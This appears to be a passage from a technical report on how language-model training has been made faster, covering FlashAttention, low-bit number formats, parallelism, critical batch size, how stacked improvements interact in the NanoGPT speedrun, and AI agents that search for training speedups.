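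4. It repeats this for the other blocks. Dividing each output by its sum gives the same result as an ordinary softmax.
5. In the backward pass it computes the scores again, block by block, instead of loading them.

Suppose the exponentials for one query are 1 and 3 in the first block and 4 in the second. After the first block, the running sum is 4 and the output is $v_1 + 3v_2$. After the second, the sum is 8 and the output is $v_1 + 3v_2 + 4v_3$. Dividing the output by 8 gives weights of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, the same as if the chip had processed all three scores at once.

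Exponentials of large scores can overflow, so the program subtracts the largest score so far, $m$. When a new block raises the maximum to $m'$, it rescales what it has already accumulated. Slightly simplified, the updates to the sum $\ell$ and the output $o$ are

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o \leftarrow e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

On an A100, Dao and colleagues measured 13% more arithmetic than in ordinary attention (75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion) because of the recomputation. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4, and attention took much less time. The gain for a whole training run depended on the baseline:

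| What they timed | Baseline | Baseline time | With FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone, GPT-2 medium | Standard attention | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms | 5.7× |
| Training GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5× |
| Training GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7× |
| Training BERT-large | NVIDIA's MLPerf 1.1 code | 20.0 min | 17.4 min | 1.15× |

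Hugging Face's general-purpose library was the slowest starting point. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's code for training large models, and NVIDIA's record-setting MLPerf entry already contained many hardware optimisations. BERT-large also used texts of only 512 tokens, so there was less attention computation to speed up. The gain can be small for other kinds of model too. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) measured a 14% speedup of the forward and backward passes in a text-to-image model.

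### FlashAttention on newer chips

FlashAttention has needed a new version for each new generation of chips. On NVIDIA's H100, FlashAttention-3 was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

The next chip, the B200, more than doubled the rate of matrix multiplication, from about 1,000 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, but other parts of the chip did not speed up as much. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that each of the B200's processors does 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, the same number as on the H100. For a typical block in the forward pass, the matrix products and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. In the backward pass, traffic to the chip's internal memory takes 3,328 cycles, more than the 2,560 for arithmetic.

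FlashAttention-4 therefore works on two blocks at a time, so one can use the matrix units while the other computes exponentials. It also approximates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, computed on units that would otherwise be idle. The approximation error is smaller than the error from rounding the results to 16 bits. FlashAttention-4 rescales the running output only when the maximum score has risen enough to affect numerical stability.

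FlashAttention-4 reaches at most 71% of the B200's peak. The developers' blog post, *FlashAttention-4*, reports that the forward pass is 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language that makes kernels easier to write. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques, and the latest cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4. A team that keeps its software up to date may therefore already have most of this gain.

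Developers, and more recently AI systems, keep finding improvements to attention kernels, but these now save little time. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% over 24 test cases. With the mask that language models use, its backward pass was 8.0% faster but its forward pass was 1.5% slower. If attention takes 20% of a training step, a 7.3% gain shortens the whole step by less than 1.5%.

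### Training with fewer bits

Storing each number in fewer bits reduces the data a chip has to move and usually lets it multiply faster. The H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is twice its 16-bit rate. On newer chips, 4-bit arithmetic is two to three times as fast as 8-bit and takes half the memory, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's 4-bit format.

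The price is coarser rounding:

| Format | Bits | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1.0000001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1.008 |
| FP8 (the more precise version) | 8 | 1.125 |
| FP4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Rounding error can stop a weight from learning. If a weight is 1 in BF16 and the optimiser adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1. Repeated updates of this size never move the weight, even if they all have the same sign. Developers therefore usually store the weights in 32 bits and round only the copies used in matrix products.

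In low precision, small gradients can also round to zero, and large values can overflow and make the loss undefined. Low-precision recipes therefore give each small group of numbers its own scale factor. A single large value can still force a scale that rounds the small values in its group to zero. Many recipes first rotate the vectors with a Hadamard transform, which spreads a large value over many entries.

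A third kind of error comes from biased rounding. FP4 has no value between 2 and 3, so ordinary rounding always turns 2.3 into 2. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 30% of the time and 2 otherwise, which is right on average. This adds noise, but the noise partly cancels over many steps, whereas a consistent error in the gradient accumulates.

Training with 8 bits is now fairly routine. DeepSeek-V3's developers ran most of its matrix products in FP8. In their tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit baseline. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that 4-bit training reached accuracy comparable to FP8 after several trillion tokens.

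*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, reports less favourable results for 4-bit training. It covers a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion, 3.2 billion of them active, each trained on a trillion tokens. The best recipe, Mosaic, combines random rotations, better choices of scale factor and a less noisy way to avoid bias in the gradients, and keeps the last 15% of the layers in BF16.

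Mosaic's final training loss was just under 1.2% above the BF16 baseline for the dense model and just under 0.81% above it for the mixture-of-experts model. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe did worse by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Repeated runs differed by at most about 0.06%, so these gaps are too large to be variation between runs. On benchmarks, the differences between the two 4-bit recipes were mostly within noise.

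When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the dense model in 4 bits, training looked fine at first but diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often ranked higher early on. The gap to BF16 widened as the learning rate decayed. A short trial can therefore detect a recipe that fails outright but can't establish that 4-bit training is safe for a long run.

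The paper doesn't report a training speedup, so any time saved by using 4 bits has to be estimated. By Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb that a 2% difference in loss can be worth 40% in compute, closing gaps of 0.8% and 1.2% would take roughly 15% and 22% more compute. If matrix products take up half of an 8-bit step and 4-bit arithmetic makes them twice as fast, the step becomes 1.33× faster. Assuming the 8-bit run has no loss gap of its own, the net speedup is about 1.16× with the smaller gap and 1.09× with the larger one. A model whose matrix products take up more of the step would gain more.

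### The utilisation ceiling

On the same chips and with the same number format, raising utilisation can speed up a run at 40% by at most $1/0.4 = 2.5\times$. In practice the limit is lower. Even FlashAttention-4, a single operation that specialists tuned for one chip, reaches only 71%. A whole run at 71% would be about 1.8 times as fast as one at 40%.

Large runs mostly fall between 20 and 45%:

- *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives 38 to 43% for the 405-billion-parameter version on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s.
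- DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 2.8 million GPU-hours of its final run, the $6ND$ formula gives about a third of the chips' 16-bit peak, or a sixth of their 8-bit peak.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* figure from 2026, on the newer B300, was 21%.

Low utilisation figures can have causes other than bad engineering. DeepSeek's percentage halves if it is measured against the chips' peak 8-bit speed instead of their 16-bit peak, though the run takes the same time. Faster chips also tend to lower utilisation, because operations that depend on memory and communication speed up less than arithmetic does.

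In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that hardware optimisations can't keep multiplying year after year, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. He guesses they might give 20× over a hasty first implementation and perhaps 3× over one that has had months of work. He has no experience of training language models, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on them. The NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with his argument, since only a small part of its gains came from hardware use.

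### Splitting a run across chips

When each chip is reasonably busy, the next option is to add more of them. There are three common ways to divide the work.

**Data parallelism** gives every chip a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the chips average their gradients and make the same update. With the usual averaging method, each chip sends about twice the gradient's size in data, which is about 0.5 gigabytes for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 16-bit numbers. This takes 5 milliseconds over the high-end network in Bartoldson and colleagues' list (800 gigabits per second) and 0.4 seconds over the low-end one (10 gigabits per second), longer than the entire 0.3-second step.

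**Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix across several chips. Each chip computes part of a layer's output, and the chips exchange results several times per layer. These exchanges need very fast links, so tensor parallelism is usually kept within one machine or one tightly connected group of chips.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips and passes small pieces of the batch along the line. In the forward pass the last chip has to wait for the first piece to reach it, and in the backward pass the first chip has to wait for the gradients to come back. With $p$ stages and $m$ pieces in a simple schedule, the idle share of the time is

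$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

In an eight-stage pipeline, each stage is idle 47% of the time when the batch is split into 8 pieces, and 18% when it is split into 32. Using more pieces reduces idle time but requires a larger batch unless the pieces shrink.

Large runs combine all three. For its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta split each matrix over 8 chips and the layers over 16 stages, and ran 128 such groups side by side, for a total of 16,384 chips. Doubling the number of chips from 8,192, with the batch kept at 16 million tokens, lowered the rate per chip from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second. Training was therefore 1.86 times as fast but used about 7% more chip time per token.

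That is close to ideal, but the loss grows as the work per chip shrinks. Suppose the example GPT-2 run takes 0.30 seconds of divisible work per step on 8 chips, plus a fixed 0.01 seconds for communication and other overhead:

| Chips | Seconds per step | Speedup | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.310 | 1× | 1× |
| 80 | 0.040 | 7.8× | 1.3× |
| 800 | 0.013 | 24× | 4.2× |
| No limit | 0.010 | 31× | No limit |

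Amdahl's law applies here too, with the fixed part at about 3% of the original step time. The example overstates the speedup, because in practice the overhead tends to rise with the number of chips.

### Critical batch size

Splitting a fixed batch across more chips eventually leaves each chip with too little work. Enlarging the batch gives each chip more to do, but it shortens training only if the run then needs fewer steps. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient. While noise is the main problem, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Once the gradient estimate is accurate, enlarging the batch further barely reduces the number of steps.

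*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-off with two formulas. For a batch of size $B$,

$$\text{steps} = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad \text{examples} = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

$S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps needed to reach the target, using an enormous batch. $E_{\min}$ is the fewest training examples (tokens, for a language model) needed to reach it, using a tiny batch. The critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$ equals $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. Compute is proportional to the number of examples.

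| Batch size | Steps | Examples and compute |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of $B_{\text{crit}}$ | $5\,S_{\min}$ | $1.25\,E_{\min}$ |
| $B_{\text{crit}}$ | $2\,S_{\min}$ | $2\,E_{\min}$ |
| Four times $B_{\text{crit}}$ | $1.25\,S_{\min}$ | $5\,E_{\min}$ |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute. Quadrupling both the batch size and the number of chips from that point makes training at most 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times as much compute. Even an infinite batch would only halve the number of steps. A tenfold reduction through batch size alone is possible only if a run starts below a ninth of the critical batch size, and few well-planned runs start that low.

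*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* fitted a formula in which $B_{\text{crit}}$ depends only on the loss:

$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{2 \times 10^{8}}{L^{1/0.21}} \text{ tokens}$$

At the speedrun's target loss of 3.28, this gives a critical batch size of about 700,000 tokens. The example GPT-2 run's batch of half a million tokens would then already be at 70% of the critical size, and a larger batch could cut the number of steps by at most a factor of 2.4.

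Newer measurements suggest this formula is too simple. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly in the OLMo models by continuing training from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off, and the pattern was similar at 1 and 7 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues therefore started a 1-billion-parameter run with a small batch and enlarged the batch as training went on. The run reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43% fewer steps. That could nearly halve the training time if there are enough chips for the larger batches.

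*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on model size, so long runs can use more chips efficiently than short ones. In Khona and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Muon tolerated much larger batches than AdamW. Those experiments didn't measure the critical batch size itself, but they show that it would be a mistake to reuse a value from an AdamW run for a Muon run, or from a shorter run for a longer one.

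### The shortest possible run

Training can't take less time than $S_{\min}$ times the duration of the shortest possible step, however large the budget. Each update depends on the previous one, so the steps must run in order. Each step also has a minimum duration, because its layers must run in order and every exchange between chips takes some time, even if the message is tiny.

This communication delay is still a small part of current large runs. Suppose a model has 126 layers, as the largest Llama 3.1 does, with four exchanges per layer that take 10 microseconds each. The delay totals about 5 milliseconds per step. At the rate Meta reports, a step on 16,384 chips takes about 6 seconds, so the delay is less than 0.1% of the step. If a hundred times as much computing power shortened the rest of the step to 0.06 seconds, the same delay would make the step about 8% longer. Over a million steps,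 the delay adds up to nearly an hour and a half, and training can't take less time than that.

Long before that, the run starts to waste compute as its batch nears the critical size. Below that size, a team can add chips to finish sooner with little increase in total compute. Beyond it, each further reduction in time takes more extra compute, unless a change in the recipe lowers $S_{\min}$.

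## Combining the improvements

Past the critical batch size, adding chips saves little time, so a tenfold cut on fixed hardware requires several changes to the training method. Their combined gain can equal the product of their separate gains, fall well short of it, or occasionally exceed it, depending on how the changes interact.

### When gains multiply

Gains usually multiply when the changes act on different terms of the time formula, such as the number of tokens and the utilisation.

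Suppose a new optimiser cuts the tokens needed to reach the target by a factor of 1.3, and better kernels raise utilisation by a factor of 1.2. The kernels speed up each step by the same factor regardless of how many steps the run takes, so the run is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times as fast.

The speedups from two changes to the same term can also multiply, but they are more likely to overlap because both changes correct the same fault, as the variant Muon-SW and better-tuned weight decay did. Sometimes one change works only with another, as when Inception could train at five times the learning rate only with batch normalisation.

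An invented run that takes 60 minutes at the start shows the three cases:

| Relationship (invented numbers) | A only | B only | Both | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 min | 48 min | 32 min | 32 min |
| Overlapping | 40 min | 40 min | 38 min | 27 min |
| B needs A | 40 min | 60 min | 30 min | 40 min |

Ablations of a finished recipe can understate or overstate the combined speedup. In the overlapping case, removing either A or B lengthens the run only from 38 to 40 minutes, so each looks almost worthless, but removing both adds 22 minutes. In the case where B depends on A, removing A doubles the time and removing B adds a third. Multiplying those two ablation gains gives 2.7×, but the true total is 2×.

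Time savings within a training step add together. If faster attention and faster data loading each save 30 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond step, each alone gives a 1.11× speedup and the two together give 1.25×, slightly more than 1.11 × 1.11. The same time saving therefore gives a larger percentage speedup when other improvements have already shortened the run.

### The stacking procedure

Ten candidate changes have 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many to train. Adding them one by one and then removing them one by one takes about 20 comparisons:

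1. Train the current recipe with several seeds. Record the time to the target and how much the final loss varies.
2. Add one change. If possible, set it up so that it has no effect at the first step, because any difference in the starting loss then points to a bug.
3. Retune the settings that the change is likely to affect, usually the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. If the final loss is now below the target, shorten the whole schedule until the run only just passes.
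4. Keep the change if it saves more time than the noise could explain, and compare the next one with the new recipe.
5. After the last addition, remove each change in turn, and put it back before removing the next. If one no longer helps, delete it and test the others again, since an overlapping change may now matter more.
6. Time the finished recipe against the original with new seeds, since the selection has favoured lucky runs, and repeat the comparison in a larger model.

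The measured gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are added. In the overlapping example, whichever change comes first appears to give 1.5× and the other 1.05×. Another team therefore can't use a list of gains from a combined recipe to predict how much each change would speed up their own training.

### Adding to a heavily tuned recipe

The procedure gets harder as the recipe improves. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a student project, describes trying a couple of dozen changes to the NanoGPT speedrun recipe when the record was about 81.8 seconds. About a third failed in a single run. The rest were each tested in eight runs, and most of them failed too.

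Several failures came from interactions with the existing recipe. Giving each attention head a learnable temperature, which sharpens or blurs its attention, didn't help because the recipe's position scaling already did this. The optimiser pushed every temperature back to about 1 within 200 steps. AdEMAMix and other optimisers with slow averages didn't have time to warm up in a run of fewer than 1,500 steps. Starting with shorter texts should have saved about 3 seconds, but recompiling the program at each change of length took longer than that.

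The change that worked was a small addition to attention. An attention layer's output partly repeats information about the current token that the residual connection already carries. A published method removes that part completely, but in the speedrun it left the loss at 3.28155, just above the 3.28 target. The students instead let each head in six layers learn how much to remove. This lowered the loss enough to shorten the schedule from 1,440 to 1,410 steps.

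| Recipe, on eight H200 chips | Seconds | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,440 steps | 80.40 | 3.2794 |
| Original, 1,410 steps | 78.76 | 3.2832 (misses the target) |
| With the learned removal, 1,410 steps | 79.85 | 3.2787 |

The shorter schedule saved 1.64 seconds and the extra operations added 1.09, for a net speedup of 0.7%. djdumpling concludes from this that replacing a component is harder than adding one, because a replacement has to beat something that skilled people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. By the same reasoning, a replacement that fails in a heavily tuned recipe might have helped if it had been tuned as much.

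### Two direct tests of multiplication

Few researchers have measured a combined gain and compared it with the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues did so for their small language models, and the figures that Patel and Han published through the Dwarkesh Podcast allow the same comparison for better recipes and better data.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
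| What they combined | The transformer and later changes to it | Recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 |
| Product of the separate gains | 21.7× | 44× |
| Gain measured together | 7.9× | 15× |
| Share kept on a logarithmic scale | 67% | 71% |

The 44× is 12.0 × 3.7. The 15× comes from a joint gain of 1.57× a year, since $1.57^6 \approx 15$. Logarithms are the right scale for the last row because they turn multiplication into addition:

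$$\frac{\log 7.9}{\log 21.7} \approx 0.67, \qquad \frac{\log 15}{\log 44} \approx 0.71$$

The similarity comes from calculations on two small experiments, and there is no reason to expect 70% elsewhere. Patel and Han give an interval of 1.49 to 1.65× for the yearly joint gain, which compounds to 11 to 20× over six years and implies a share of 63 to 79%. The low end, 11×, is below the 12× they found for data alone. Still, 70% is useful as a planning allowance. If it held, a combined gain of 10× would require changes whose separate gains multiply to about 27×.

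The two shortfalls may have different causes. Gundlach and colleagues found most of their separate gains by reverting one component of a modern transformer at a time. By the logic of the 60-minute example, overlap would make the product of such gains too small. A product that is too large suggests that the modern components depend on one another, so an old component does more harm in a modern recipe than it did in an old recipe. Limited tuning would add to the harm, because the settings also suit the modern recipe.

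Patel and Han describe their two kinds of gain as mostly independent, which seems to conflict with losing two-thirds of the expected factor. Their evidence comes from models trained on a grid of seven recipes and seven corpora, each with $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They fitted each benchmark score as an average plus a recipe effect plus a data effect, and this explained 88% of the variance.

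The fit describes scores, and converting them into compute gains depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. Compute gains can therefore fail to multiply even when score gains add exactly. Suppose better data adds 6 points, a better recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If each improved version gains 6 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the changes are worth 10× and 3.2× separately, or 32× when multiplied. But if the combined version gains 7.5 points per tenfold increase, its 9 added points are worth only $10^{9/7.5} \approx 16\times$.

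The fit also covers all 49 combinations, while the joint gain depends only on the oldest recipe-corpus pair and the newest. An interaction confined to the newest recipes and corpora could therefore affect the joint gain but would hardly change the overall fit. The grid had one run per combination, so interactions can't be separated from noise in the unexplained 12%.

### Rules of the NanoGPT speedrun

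The longest public record of combined speedups is the NanoGPT speedrun, where each winning entry is a complete training recipe that had to beat the previous one. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants must use fixed hardware, train on a fixed stream of FineWeb tokens, and submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is at most 3.28. The model can use only about 124 million parameters per token, but entrants can change almost anything else, including the architecture, batch size and sequence length.

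The recorded times exclude compiling the code, which takes about five minutes the first time, several times as long as a recent record run. After record 21, the organisers banned a compiler option that saved about 3 seconds of training but added 25 untimed minutes. Together with a small change to the warm-up rule, the ban raised that record from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. Someone who trains the model only once would therefore save much less time than the records suggest.

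### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

The contest started from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. It took 36 contributors to cut that time 31-fold by March 2026, and the five largest steps all came in the first six months:

| Date | What changed | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45.0 to 31.4 | 1.43× |
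| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26× |
| October 2024 | New activation function, normalised queries and keys, some layers starting at zero, padded embeddings | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47× |
| November 2024 | Extra skip connections, momentum warm-up, a cap on output scores | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32× |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, with much longer texts | 7.2 to 5.0 | 1.43× |

Together, these steps give a speedup of about 5×, nearly half of the 31× total on a logarithmic scale. The first step includes a better learning rate, so part of the 31× comes from correcting a poorly tuned baseline. Muon gave 1.26× when it first appeared, or 1.41× counting the improvements that followed a week later. Its developers report 1.35×.

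Progress then became slower and steadier. According to an analysis by METR (2026), no record after number 19, set in January 2025, cut the time by more than 8%, but together the later records cut it by 57%. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour before then and about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, afterwards. The earlier figure was lower mostly because contributors were applying existing research. These figures are very uncertain, since they rely on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

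In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that the company's automated research system had reached 77.5 seconds, down from a previous best of 79.7. Wang (2026) gives 77.34 seconds for the same result. Both figures come from announcements rather than the contest's own list of records. If they are confirmed, the total speedup is about 35×. Small differences between reported times mean little unless the runs used the same machine. When djdumpling ran a recent record's code on rented H100s, it took 85.9 seconds, several seconds longer than official times from that period.

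### Where the 31× came from

METR classified each of the 77 records by how obvious its idea was and where the idea came from. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a library or adjusting one setting, and moderate ones, which need some expertise, together gave a speedup of about 21×. Deeper ideas, such as Muon, multiplied that by another 1.5, for a total of 31×.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
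|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

The categories describe what a contributor had to do, not how hard the idea was to find. Record 12, for example, mostly consisted of switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated library somebody else had written. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, whereas a third of the later records were inventions. The classification is also one researcher's judgement, made with the help of an AI system.

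Token counts confirm that the contest gained mainly by using fewer operations. By early 2025, the record run needed 13.7 times fewer tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion) and took 15 times less time (3 minutes instead of 45). Tokens per second had therefore increased only about 1.1-fold, which agrees with the 1.1× that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates for the whole contest.

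Engineering still mattered. Spreading Muon's extra work across the chips gave 1.16×, a new version of PyTorch gave 1.09×, and using 16-bit numbers for more of the calculation gave 1.05×. These three records multiply to 1.33×, more than the net figure for the whole contest. Other changes probably made the arithmetic less efficient, and some engineering only recovered that loss. For example, Muon's first version gave every chip extra work that a later record divided among them.

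Engineering mattered more in some periods than in others. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the seconds saved by each of 16 changes from 2025. The ten changes to the model or training method add up to 19 seconds, including 4 from varying the batch size during the run and 1.5 from removing the first layer's perceptron. The other six were engineering changes and add up to 9 seconds. The largest saving among them was 3 seconds, from FlashAttention-3.

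### Transfer to larger models

A recipe tuned for one small model could easily fail on a larger one. Jordan tested this by scaling the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. The resulting model matched that GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, 2.5× cheaper than Karpathy's reproduction, which cost $576. At the time, the recipe trained the small model 3.4 to 3.8× faster than the baseline. The two comparisons use different targets, but a good part of the gain evidently survived a twelvefold increase in size.

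The contest also has a track for a 350-million-parameter model. Most of its progress came in essentially one step, when contributors carried over the changes from the small track. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares loss curves at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and finds similar gains, slightly larger in the small model. Jordan expects some of the methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, but nobody has tested the full 2026 recipe near that size.

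### The tabular and AlexNet comparisons

Improvements have accumulated even faster in a newer contest. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a speedrun for nanoTabPFN, a small model that learns from artificial datasets how to make predictions about real tables. The model must match the average score of a random forest, a standard older method, on a set of real tables. The time needed on a single L40S GPU fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup.

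The record run uses 22 times fewer artificial datasets than the baseline. If the datasets are of similar size, the remaining 3.7× speedup comes from processing each one faster. That is a much larger share of the total speedup than in the NanoGPT speedrun, so the tabular baseline probably ran inefficiently. The measured time excludes dataset generation.

Hernandez and Brown, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, studied a longer period in image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. This is a reduction in operations rather than time, and it comes from comparing separately published networks instead of adding changes to one recipe. AlexNet's accuracy was also easy to reach by 2019, so the saving could be different at the accuracy developers want today.

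### The cost of matching GPT-2

The largest of these totals is the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, says that many of the latest improvements to his nanochat recipe came from the speedrun. To separate their effect from that of cheaper chips, the cost of a run can be written as

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{utilisation} \times \text{peak operations per dollar}}$$

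Published figures allow a rough split. In 2019 OpenAI used 32 devices for 168 hours. Each device had a peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second and cost $8 an hour. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* assumes ten passes over the training text, which gives about $9.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The nanochat run that Mintlify documents used $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, at about $3 per chip-hour.

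| Term | 2019 | 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $9.6 \times 10^{20}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 22× |
| Peak operations per dollar | $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 13× |
| Utilisation | 12% | 25% | 2.1× |

The three factors multiply to about 590×. Cheaper peak arithmetic accounts for 40% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Its 13× gain includes the move to lower precision, because it is calculated from the H100's 8-bit peak. Using the 16-bit peak instead would make that gain about 6× and the improvement in utilisation about 4×.

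The number of passes is the weakest assumption, because OpenAI never published it. With 20 passes instead of ten, the saving in operations would be 44× and utilisation would hardly have changed. The two factors together come to about 47× regardless of the number of passes, and this is the part that better recipes, data and code could explain. About 3× of the 47× probably comes from the training text and from repeating it less often. The target is also an average over 22 benchmarks rather than a loss, which may favour training text that resembles the benchmarks.

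### Starting points of the tenfold cuts

The speedruns show that stacked changes can cut training time more than tenfold on fixed hardware. The NanoGPT contest passed a tenfold cut on 4 December 2024, six months after the baseline, with a record of 4.41 minutes. Over the next 15 months the time fell by a further factor of 3.1. In the first six months contributors could draw on years of published research, and a team whose recipe is as old as the baseline could do the same. A team that uses rotary encoding, Muon and fast attention already has much of that speedup.

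Both contests also make it unusually easy to combine improvements. The target loss is fixed, so contributors can tune the schedule to reach it. A trial in the NanoGPT contest takes minutes, so a contributor can repeat it enough times to detect a gain of 1%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, and repeating a run of that size to test the removal of even one improvement is not feasible. Developers at that scale have to use smaller models to choose which improvements to combine, and assume that the gains and the interactions between them will stay the same in the full run.

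## Searching for improvements with AI agents

Speeding up a heavily tuned recipe takes many trials, and most fail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each trial takes minutes and produces a single number, so a program can run trials without supervision. AI agents, in which a language model writes code, runs it and chooses what to try next, now run such trials for days at a time. They have set records in several contests, mostly by tuning and combining methods that people had already published.

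### The search loop

An agent repeats six steps:

1. **Propose a change.** The agent reads the current code and its notes on earlier experiments, then picks something to try, such as a lower weight decay for the attention layers.
2. **Edit the code.**
3. **Run it.** The new version trains on fixed hardware, often with a single seed as a first screen.
4. **Score it.** A separate program checks that the loss meets the target and reports the time or the number of steps.
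5. **Keep or discard it.** If the new version beats the best one so far by more than the noise, it becomes the starting point for the next change.
6. **Record the result.** The notes should include failures, so that the agent doesn't repeat them. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and a search that lasts days exceeds that limit, so the agent also needs the notes to pick up where it left off.

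Searches differ mainly in step 5. Always building on the best version is quick but can lead to a dead end, so some searches keep several versions and branch from each.

### From Lion to AlphaEvolve

Researchers used this kind of automated search before AI agents. In 2023, researchers at Google wrote optimisers as short programs, started from AdamW, and had a computer insert, delete or alter lines at random. Each new program trained a small model, and the most successful programs became the starting points for further changes. The researchers simplified one of the resulting programs into Lion, which did well in their own tests but not in AlgoPerf's.

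Most random edits break a program, but a language model's edits are more likely to work because it has learned from a great deal of code and many papers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models propose edits, scores the results automatically, and shows the models some of the best programs so far when it asks for more. The company reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

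By Amdahl's law, those two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. Still, a 1% saving on a run the size of Llama 3.1's is about 300,000 GPU-hours.

### Rediscovering known speedups

The speedrun's public history makes it possible to test whether agents can find improvements that people have already found. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. (They left out a record that came only from upgrading PyTorch.) In each task, the agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next. The score is the share of the speedup that it recovers:

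$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{next}}}$$

The FlexAttention record, for example, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.0. An agent that got from 7.2 to 6.1 would have recovered half of the speedup.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 with five search methods, and each search could try about 20 versions of the code. The agents could get up to three kinds of hint about the next record: pseudocode, a description in plain words, and a short paper.

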